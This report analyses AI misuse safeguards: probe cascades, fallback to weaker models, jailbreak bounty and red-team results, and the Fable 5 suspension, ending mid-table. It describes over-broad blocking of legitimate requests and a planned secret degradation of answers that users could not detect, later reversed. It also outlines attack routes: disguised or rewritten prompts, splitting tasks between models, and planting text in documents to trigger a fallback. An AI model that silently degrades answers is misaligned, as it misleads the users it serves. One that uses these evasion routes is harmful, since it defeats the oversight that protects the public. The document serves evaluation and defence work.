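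In tests with probes on Llama-3.2-1B and with Gemma-3-27B as the larger model, the new method improved AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over the older method when the system could escalate at most 35% of conversations. When Gemma was replaced with a model that was usually worse than the probe, few conversations were worth escalating. The older method still escalated as many as the limit allowed, while the new one could escalate fewer.

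The method also provides a statistical guarantee. It tests thresholds on held-out examples, starting with the strictest, and keeps only those that meet the budget with 90% confidence. The guarantee holds only while live conversations resemble the held-out ones, so a new kind of attack or a sudden change in what users ask could break it. Half of the test conversations were also high-stakes, a much larger share than in normal traffic.

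Their analysis gives another reason to combine scores as Anthropic does. Averaging the two scores equally halves both the benefit when the larger model is right and the probe wrong, and the harm when the reverse is true. Averaging doesn't save any computation, because the system still has to run the larger model.

Anthropic's system sends an exchange to the second stage when the probe's score crosses a threshold. A better rule for choosing cases would save little money, because the second stage already runs on only 5.5% of traffic. Escalating harmful exchanges that the probe now scores as harmless would be more valuable, but to find them, a developer has to run the second stage on a sample of the traffic that the probe lets through.

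## When is a flagged request sent to a less capable model?

A system can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic built this kind of fallback into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other topics. OpenAI leaves the choice to users, who can retry a prompt on a weaker model.

### What a system can do after a flag

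| Action | What the user receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | A false alarm costs the user the whole answer |
| Stop mid-answer | The text written so far | Harmful text may already have reached the user |
| Warn | The full answer and a warning | Someone who intends harm can ignore it |
| Review later | The full answer | Any harm may be done before anyone looks |
| Offer a retry | A refusal and the option of a weaker model | The user has to notice the option and use it |
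| Switch automatically | The weaker model's answer | The answer may be worse, and may still help an attacker |

Developers combine these actions. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests and to study false alarms. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or ban it.

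### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5, released to everyone, has classifiers that check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal.

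Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might use the new model for dangerous research that looks like ordinary science. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model sooner. The older classifiers stayed in place, so Fable 5 can refuse a request about making a weapon but pass a routine laboratory question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

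### Hidden degradation and the reversal

Anthropic initially planned a different response to requests about frontier model development, such as help with building the systems that train a new large language model. In the first version of the system card, it wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not switch to another model, a passage that Willison quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. Mowshowitz quotes the three methods that Anthropic listed:

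- Prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to change its behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model by training only a small number of weights.

Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic said it also wanted to avoid speeding up developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

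Keeping the switch secret helps a developer because a visible switch shows users which requests triggered the classifier, and a determined rival can then reword them until one gets through. But secrecy also hides false alarms. A researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether the question was hard, the model was weak or the safeguard had misfired, and so could not have reported the error.

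Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics wouldn't be able to reliably measure the model's abilities or use it for AI research in the public interest. Lambert also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned.

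Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and announced that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card on 11 June and disclosed there that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards had caused repeated reasoning failures, which it treated as possible signs of distress in the model. It said the launched version had not increased such signs.

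After the reversal, the company kept the restriction but no longer hid it. The company says its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect most AI research, but it warns in its developer documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them.

### Does a probe trigger the switch?

According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the live cybersecurity safeguards are a cascade modelled on the company's earlier guardrail. A probe checks all traffic, and an external classifier checks the exchanges that the probe escalates. On this description, a cybersecurity request is sent to a less capable model only if the probe escalates the exchange, but the probe can't switch models on its own.

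Anthropic trained these detectors on harmful cyber exchanges, then added examples that imitate jailbreaks and attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

The documents don't make clear whether the safeguards for biology, chemistry, distillation and frontier development use probes, because Anthropic refers only to "classifiers". Its launch announcement defines these as "separate AI systems", which sounds like external classifiers, but it uses the same definition for the cyber safeguards, which include a probe.

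| Topic | Detector described by Anthropic | Action in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Probe, then external classifier | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | "Classifiers" | Opus 4.8 answers most requests; older classifiers block some weapons questions |
| Distillation | "Classifiers" | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Frontier model development | "Classifiers" | Opus 4.8 answers, in place of the original hidden degradation |

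The table shows the arrangement for Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 also uses a probe, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the same two stages for it. If these stages flag a request as a cybersecurity risk, Opus 4.8 answers it. Biology questions aren't rerouted to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in that field.

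The checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. A document the model opens while working on a harmless request can therefore trigger a fallback. In principle, somebody else could cause this by planting alarming text in the document.

### What happens through the programming interface

Many people use Claude through products that other companies have built on Anthropic's programming interface, or API. In these products, flagged requests are refused by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API usually names the policy area that triggered the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio", and developers have to set up a fallback themselves.

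Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this differs from the automatic handover described at launch. The API also reports a refusal as a successful response, so a product that only checks for errors will not detect it.

A developer who wants a fallback can list up to three models for the API to try in order, or let Anthropic choose one based on the topic. The response includes the name of the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. Some refusals have no recommended fallback. For instance, a request for the model to print its internal reasoning stays refused under Anthropic's default setting.

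A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If the API is streaming the answer, the weaker model continues from the text the user has already received. Otherwise, the API discards the unfinished text and the weaker model starts over. Later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop again.

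In June, the API allowed only Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5, according to the documentation for UK AISI's evaluation software. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now lists both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as fallbacks for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic does not publish which model its default setting selects for each topic. In its own apps, the rule at launch was to use the most recent Opus model. That would now be Opus 5.5, but the API does not list it as a fallback for Fable, so the apps may no longer follow the rule exactly.

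### How often does Fable fall back?

Anthropic has published several figures, which measure different things:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with Fable 5 in early use | Fewer than 5% included a fallback |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks | 20.9% of attempts fell back |
| ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | Safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts |

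The ExploitBench result shows that the safeguards detect obvious, undisguised offensive work. The Terminal-Bench result is more worrying for ordinary users because many of the fallbacks were probably false alarms. Its tasks represent real coding work, though some may involve security.

The 5% figure is also a poor guide to how often any particular user will see a fallback, because a session can contain one request or hundreds, as Heloir Yan notes. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a flag, a chat with 10 requests would include a fallback 4.9% of the time, and a coding task with 100 requests would include one 39% of the time. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models is largest on longer tasks, so the people with the most reason to use it may also be switched away from it most often.

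A single false alarm can affect much more than one answer. In the Terminal-Bench test, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task after a flag.

### "What is protein?" and other false alarms

In the best-known false alarm, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and was switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally. It is unclear whether Anthropic had changed the rules, the detector or the threshold.

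Anthropic had decided to send most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so even a perfect biology detector would have flagged this question about protein. If flagging it was a mistake, the cause was the broad rule, and a more accurate probe would not have corrected it.

Security professionals face a similar problem because Anthropic's cyber safeguards deliberately cover work that can serve either attack or defence. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for such work, with access through its Cyber Verification Program. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, may therefore lose access to Fable 5 even when the classifier works as intended. ALICE, one of the outside testers that Anthropic hired, also found that the safeguards blocked borderline tasks inconsistently.

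Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charged for such refusals in biology, frontier development and requests for internal reasoning, because it had measured few false positives there. It did not charge for them in cybersecurity or a general category of other harms. This suggests that false positives remained more common in cybersecurity, but Anthropic has not published the rates. The company also decides what counts as a false positive, so a biologist who disagrees with its rule might count many more.

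Anthropic changed some safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Cyber requests trigger a fallback less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. The difference could reflect better detection, narrower rules or both.

### OpenAI's retry option

OpenAI's retry option for GPT-5.6, in ChatGPT and Codex, lets users decide whether to accept a weaker answer. They can instead rephrase the question or apply for vetted access.

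This is less convenient than an automatic switch, particularly in a long coding task that runs unattended, but the user can't mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's. Anthropic's apps address that risk with a notice. The two designs are much the same for an attacker, because both give access to the weaker model.

OpenAI does not name the less capable models in its description of the option. The choice of model matters because even Luna, the least capable GPT-5.6 model, is rated High in cybersecurity and biology.

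### How this differs from routing to save money

Some services also use weaker models to cut costs. A router built for that purpose selects easy requests that a cheap model can answer well, while a safety fallback selects requests for which the stronger model might give too much help. Mistakes in either system can waste money or produce a poor answer, but a mistake in a safety system may also let a dangerous request through.

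In Anthropic's API, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers a safety fallback to another model. If Fable is overloaded or a customer has reached a usage limit, the API returns an error instead.

A fallback can still make an answer cheaper. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, and the API charges for each attempt at the rate of the model that ran it. But if Fable has already returned part of an answer before the switch, the user pays for both models.

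### When does switching beat refusing?

A simple calculation shows why a developer might switch models at a lower level of suspicion than it would require for a refusal. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. H_strong is the harm if the stronger model answers a harmful request, H_weak is the harm if the weaker model answers it, and C is the cost of acting on a harmless request. Acting is better than answering normally when

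p × (H_strong − H_weak) > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the harm that the action prevents on average, and the right side is the average cost of false alarms. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the action is worthwhile:

p > C / (C + H_strong − H_weak)

In an invented example, a harmful request causes 1,000 units of harm if the stronger model answers it and 100 if the weaker one does. Refusing a harmless request causes 10 units of harm, and giving it a weaker answer causes 2.

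A refusal prevents all 1,000 units of harm, so H_weak is zero and the threshold is 10/1,010, or 0.99%. Fallback prevents 900 units, so its threshold is 2/902, or 0.22%. The developer should therefore start switching models when about 1 request in 450 is harmful, but a refusal is better than a normal answer only when about 1 in 100 is harmful.

Above the 0.99% threshold, fallback is still better than refusal until p reaches 7.4%. Compared with fallback, refusal prevents another 100 units of harm for each harmful request but adds 8 units of loss for each false alarm, so it is better only when p × 100 is greater than (1 − p) × 8. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

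| Probability of harm | Answer normally | Fall back | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | Answer normally |
| 1% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 | Fall back |
| 5% | 50.0 | 6.9 | 9.5 | Fall back |
| 10% | 100.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 | Refuse |

The 0.22% threshold also helps explain why a system might run a second check before switching models. In the earlier example with one harmful exchange in 100,000, about 1 in 5,500 of the exchanges that the probe escalated was harmful. That is about 0.02%, which is below the threshold, so switching all of them would do more harm than good. After the second check, 1 in 50 flagged exchanges (2%) was harmful, and switching was the best choice.

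The p in this formula has to be the actual probability that a request is harmful. A probe score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of requests with that score are harmful, especially if half of the probe's training examples were harmful and almost none of the live traffic is. A developer would need to check a sample of live requests at each score to find out what fraction were harmful.

### If the weaker model is also dangerous

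Sending flagged requests to a weaker model only helps if that model is much less useful to an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) states that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. Anthropic's tests show that this depends on the task. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.

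| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| Steps completed towards Chrome exploits | 78% | 40% | 49% |
| Known vulnerabilities reproduced in CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

Opus 4.8 is far worse than the original model at turning Firefox flaws into working attacks, but almost as good at reproducing known vulnerabilities. The test scores behind this comparison don't measure harm, and an attacker would also have to get past Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

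The invented harms of 1,000 and 100 imply a 90% reduction, as in the Firefox test. If the weaker model could instead cause 900 units of harm, the threshold for fallback would rise to 2/102, or 1.96%. By then, refusal would already be the better choice, so the developer would never have a reason to fall back. In general, fallback is the best choice at some level of suspicion only if

cost of a false fallback / cost of a false refusal < 1 − H_weak/H_strong

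In the original example, fallback carries 20% of the penalty of refusal and prevents 90% of the harm, so it is useful over a wide range. If it prevented only 7% of the harm, its penalty would have to be less than 7% of the penalty of refusal for it to be useful.

A strong counterargument is that anyone can choose Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker refused by Fable can still ask Opus the same question. If every attacker did that, refusal would prevent 900 units of harm, the same as fallback, but would burden harmless users more. Fallback would then always be better than refusal, however dangerous Opus 4.8 was. The remaining danger would come from offering Opus 4.8 at all, and the remedy would be better safeguards on that model.

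In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated red-teamer tried to get several models to complete short offensive cyber tasks, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's announcement, the red-teamer started again "when blocked", so the 5% appears to come from a version of Fable that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. With fallback on, the red-teamer might have completed many more tasks through Opus 4.8, but it could have completed those by using Opus 4.8 directly.

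### Tasks shared between two models

The calculation treats each request separately, but an attacker can split a project between the two models. Fable might plan the work and solve the difficult parts that look harmless, while Opus 4.8 handles the steps that trigger a flag. The result could be more dangerous than anything Opus 4.8 could produce alone, so tests of Opus 4.8 alone could underestimate H_weak. Anthropic's automated red-teamer could break tasks into smaller pieces because real attackers can do the same.

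A handover in the middle of a task raises a similar problem. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged attempts after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. In a product with automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 could take over a conversation that already contained work by Fable 5, the stronger model. Anthropic says Fable 5 gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers consistently fire, but this doesn't follow if they fire late. The launch announcement reports that Fable made no progress in cyber evaluations that blocked flagged responses, so its early turns may have contained little that Opus could use. Testing the complete two-model system on long tasks would show more directly whether Opus benefits from Fable's earlier work.

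### Benchmark scores from a mixture of models

Fallback also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score includes the 20.9% of its attempts that Opus 4.8 finished.

If Fable had matched Mythos 5's average on the attempts without a fallback, and Opus 4.8 had matched its own average on the others, the combined score would have been

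0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The attempts that fell back would have had to succeed only about 70% of the time to produce that score. The handover may have disrupted the work, the flagged tasks may have been harder than average, and some of the difference could be chance. Comparing the three models on the same flagged tasks would help separate these explanations.

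The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, where Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. The safeguards' effect on scores depends on how often a test touches a restricted topic, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to allow fallback. UK AISI's software lets testers specify which models should answer when Fable refuses. If testers use that setting, the score measures a combination of models; otherwise, refusals can count as failures. Published results for Fable 5 are comparable only if the testers handled its refusals the same way.

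## How well do probe-based guardrails hold against determined attackers?

Guardrails that include probes can make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, but skilled testers still find them. Anthropic's probe-based system had the best result of the four systems it compared, with one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. One vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system safer. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 42% of the attacks in an automated red-teaming test, and UK AISI broke OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing.

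### Anthropic's bounty programme

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack four successive guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Participants received eight harmful questions and looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, and attacks that worked on more questions earned more.

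Language models graded the answers. For each question, they first wrote a rubric listing the key information in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

The table shows their counts. The last column gives a 95% Poisson interval, the range of underlying rates that fit each count reasonably well.

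| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production-grade, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

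Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system. That system was the cheapest of the four to run, so even matching the other three on robustness would have been a good result for Anthropic.

### What a single vulnerability can show

The probe-based system has the lowest rate, but its interval contains the measured rates of all three earlier systems. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, and μ is the number expected in a campaign, the probability of finding at most one is

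P(0 or 1) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ)

At the cascade's rate of 8.8 per million, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.74 vulnerabilities on average, and the probability of finding at most one is 48%. The result is about what one would expect if replacing the small classifier with a probe had not changed the rate. At the last-generation system's rate, the expected number is 3.7 and the probability of finding at most one is 12%, or about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in that rate.

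Combining the three newer systems, which all read the answer together with the prompt, makes the evidence a little stronger. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the newer ones would do this well only about 4.5% of the time. This suggests that reading whole exchanges helped, although it is easy to find a favourable grouping after seeing the results.

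Showing that the probe-based system is better than the cascade would take far more testing. If the true rates were 5.1 and 8.8 per million, a study would need roughly 7 or 8 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly 40 times as many as the probe-based system received.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because queries aren't independent. The red-teamers sent almost two queries per minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. A person who finds one vulnerability may also quickly find another like it.

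The times needed to find vulnerabilities are also inconclusive. The single attack on the probe-based system took 30 hours, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report as the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the shortest of thirteen times tends to be shorter than a single time, and the attacks on the cascade took 33 hours on average. Red-teamers also reported these times themselves.

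### Changes between the campaigns

The four campaigns differed in more than the guardrail. Before testing the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, which may hide some of the newer systems' improvement. The guarded models also changed, and a newer model may refuse more requests on its own. The researchers expect the change of model to matter little for the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depended largely on the classifiers.

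They also report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the probe-based system, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it arguably meets the second definition.

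Bounty hunters found no attack that got answers to all eight questions from either the probe-based system or the cascade without a probe. This is weak evidence that no such attack exists, because expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper doesn't report whether experts of this kind tried the probe-based system for as long.

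A successful jailbreak can still make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, using two attacks that disguise text. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker who gets past the guardrail may therefore receive bad advice, but the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

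### Google DeepMind's results

Kramár and colleagues are much less optimistic about their cyber probes. They write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible.

They tested the probes on two kinds of disguised prompt that were absent from the probes' training data. To make the first kind, they applied published jailbreaks to their harmful cyber prompts. To make the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request to hide its purpose, and an automatic grader checked that the rewritten prompt still drew a harmful response.

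| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| Rolling attention probe, MultiMax scoring | 3.58% | 22.97% | 11.48% |
| Linear probe, mean | 70.48% | 47.56% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe, MultiMax scoring | 0.8% | 3.94% | 70.49% |
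| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% | 13.11% |

The selected probe detected published jailbreaks well, and better than the language models did. But it missed nearly 18 times as many of Gemini's rewrites as of the published jailbreaks, so a good score on old jailbreaks doesn't guarantee a good score on new ones.

The two detectors that caught the most rewrites also flagged more than 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. But changing only how the selected probe combined its scores nearly halved the rewrites it missed without increasing false alarms on those conversations. The change did raise the false alarm rate on short security questions, from 6.71% to 12.75%.

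Gemini rewrote each request without any feedback from the probe, although the researchers sometimes call this test "adaptive". They had also tried refining each attack over several rounds, but this did not do significantly better. A person who could see which attempts the probe flagged might do better than either method, so 42% may underestimate the miss rate against a skilled attacker.

### Why the two companies' results differ

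Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ most in what they count as a successful attack. Google DeepMind counts every missed prompt. Anthropic counts strategies that get detailed answers to at least six of eight questions, then divides by all the queries sent while searching for them. If a strategy had an independent 42.46% chance of getting past a detector on each question, it would succeed on at least six of eight 6.7% of the time. In practice, a strategy that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, so the true figure would probably be higher.

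In Anthropic's own paper, about 1.4% of recorded attacks got a harmful answer past the probe alone. For the full system, the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was about 0.0005% of queries, almost 3,000 times lower. Much of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things, so the lower figure is not the chance that an individual harmful request gets through.

The detectors also had different information. Google DeepMind's probe read only the prompt, while Anthropic's system also evaluates the answer and uses an external classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that some disguised requests become easier to detect once the model starts to respond, because a useful answer has to reassemble the hidden content.

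How well a guardrail holds also depends on the subject of the request. Many cyberattack requests, for example, look like a defender's normal work. Anthropic writes in its framework for Fable's safeguards that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A detector with access only to the conversation can't verify either, however accurately it interprets activations.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 support the last two explanations, since it uses one monitoring design for both subjects:

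| Text judged | Biology examples missed | Cybersecurity examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Model's answer | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |

Overall, the system missed almost four times as many cybersecurity examples as biology ones. Using the answer as well as the prompt more than halved the misses in biology but helped less in cybersecurity. OpenAI built the two sets of examples separately, so one set may have been harder than the other.

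### OpenAI's search and its outside testers

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks using more than 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100, a chip for training and running AI models. Its methods included reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its attempts.

UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. The amount of compute spent on an automated search is therefore a poor measure of a system's security, since the search may keep trying variations of the same idea while a person thinks of a different one. However, UK AISI had access that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. Anthropic has likewise given government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores, and reports that this let them refine their attacks and find vulnerabilities faster. Such tests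 help find weaknesses, but they don't show how long an outsider would take.

The four private red-teaming organisations began work on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. In a separate biology exercise, red-teamers attempted six tasks that stand in for creating new biological threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI describes this as an early result.

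OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. It argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially with the number of turns. This is true only if one failure ruins the whole attempt. Suppose an attack takes 100 turns and each try has a 10% chance of getting through. An attacker who can repeat a failed turn needs 10 tries per turn on average, or 1,000 in total, and doubling the number of turns only doubles that total. Account bans make OpenAI's argument more accurate because they limit how often an attacker can retry.

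The argument doesn't help against the jailbreaks UK AISI found, some of which worked throughout long tasks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Assessments of a model's safeguards can depend on whether people consider a bypass serious, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

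Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials about the finding. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

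On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

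### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

If these tests are right, they are strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because it might have produced more serious results on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

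The guardrail still failed to block something Anthropic had designed it to block. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only requests in this margin or ambiguous work, "narrow" if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and "universal" if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

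The episode is evidence against the system as a whole, but it can't be used to judge the probe because Anthropic does not identify in its account which part of the safeguards failed.

Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many different offensive tasks it works for.
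- How little effort it takes to turn into an attack.
- How easily other people could discover it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on the last. The trade publication Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor, calling it trivial. It also criticised Anthropic for trying to write rules for the whole industry, and noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of partners.

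### The new classifier and Fable's return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop attributes the return to an agreement with the Commerce Department that included new guardrails. Anthropic had trained another classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

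The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic does not say how many tests it is based on or give a result for variations that an attacker might try next. That result could be much worse, since Google DeepMind's probe missed few known jailbreaks but many new disguises.

The fix also made false alarms more common in routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic doesn't say by how much. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon had bypassed the old safeguards, so this judgement can't mean that they were impossible to bypass.

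It is unclear what researchers have found in Fable 5 since its return. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, but the public had used the model for only about three days before the suspension. The company opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, to collect possible cyber jailbreaks. The number of serious reports it receives, and the effort behind them, would be better evidence of how well the safeguards hold than the absence of a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

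## What does a probe actually detect?

A probe detects whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. That may be harm itself, or it may be the topic, the writing style, the source dataset, or how likely the model is to comply. Recent audits found probes that scored almost perfectly on data similar to their training data but flagged most legitimate requests on dangerous topics. In one audit, training on better examples removed much of the problem, so the cause may lie more in the training data than in the activations.

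### When topic and harm coincide

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 4 if a request is about toxic chemicals and 0 if it isn't. The second is 1 if the request asks for help in hurting someone and 0 if it doesn't. A developer trains a probe on requests for help with making nerve agents, which all have the activation (4, 1), and on requests for recipes, which all have (0, 0).

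A simple way to fit a linear probe is to subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and use the result as the weights. Here the weights are (4, 1). The nerve agent requests score 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 and the recipes score 0, so the developer puts the threshold halfway, at 8.5.

| Request | Activation | Score | Flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
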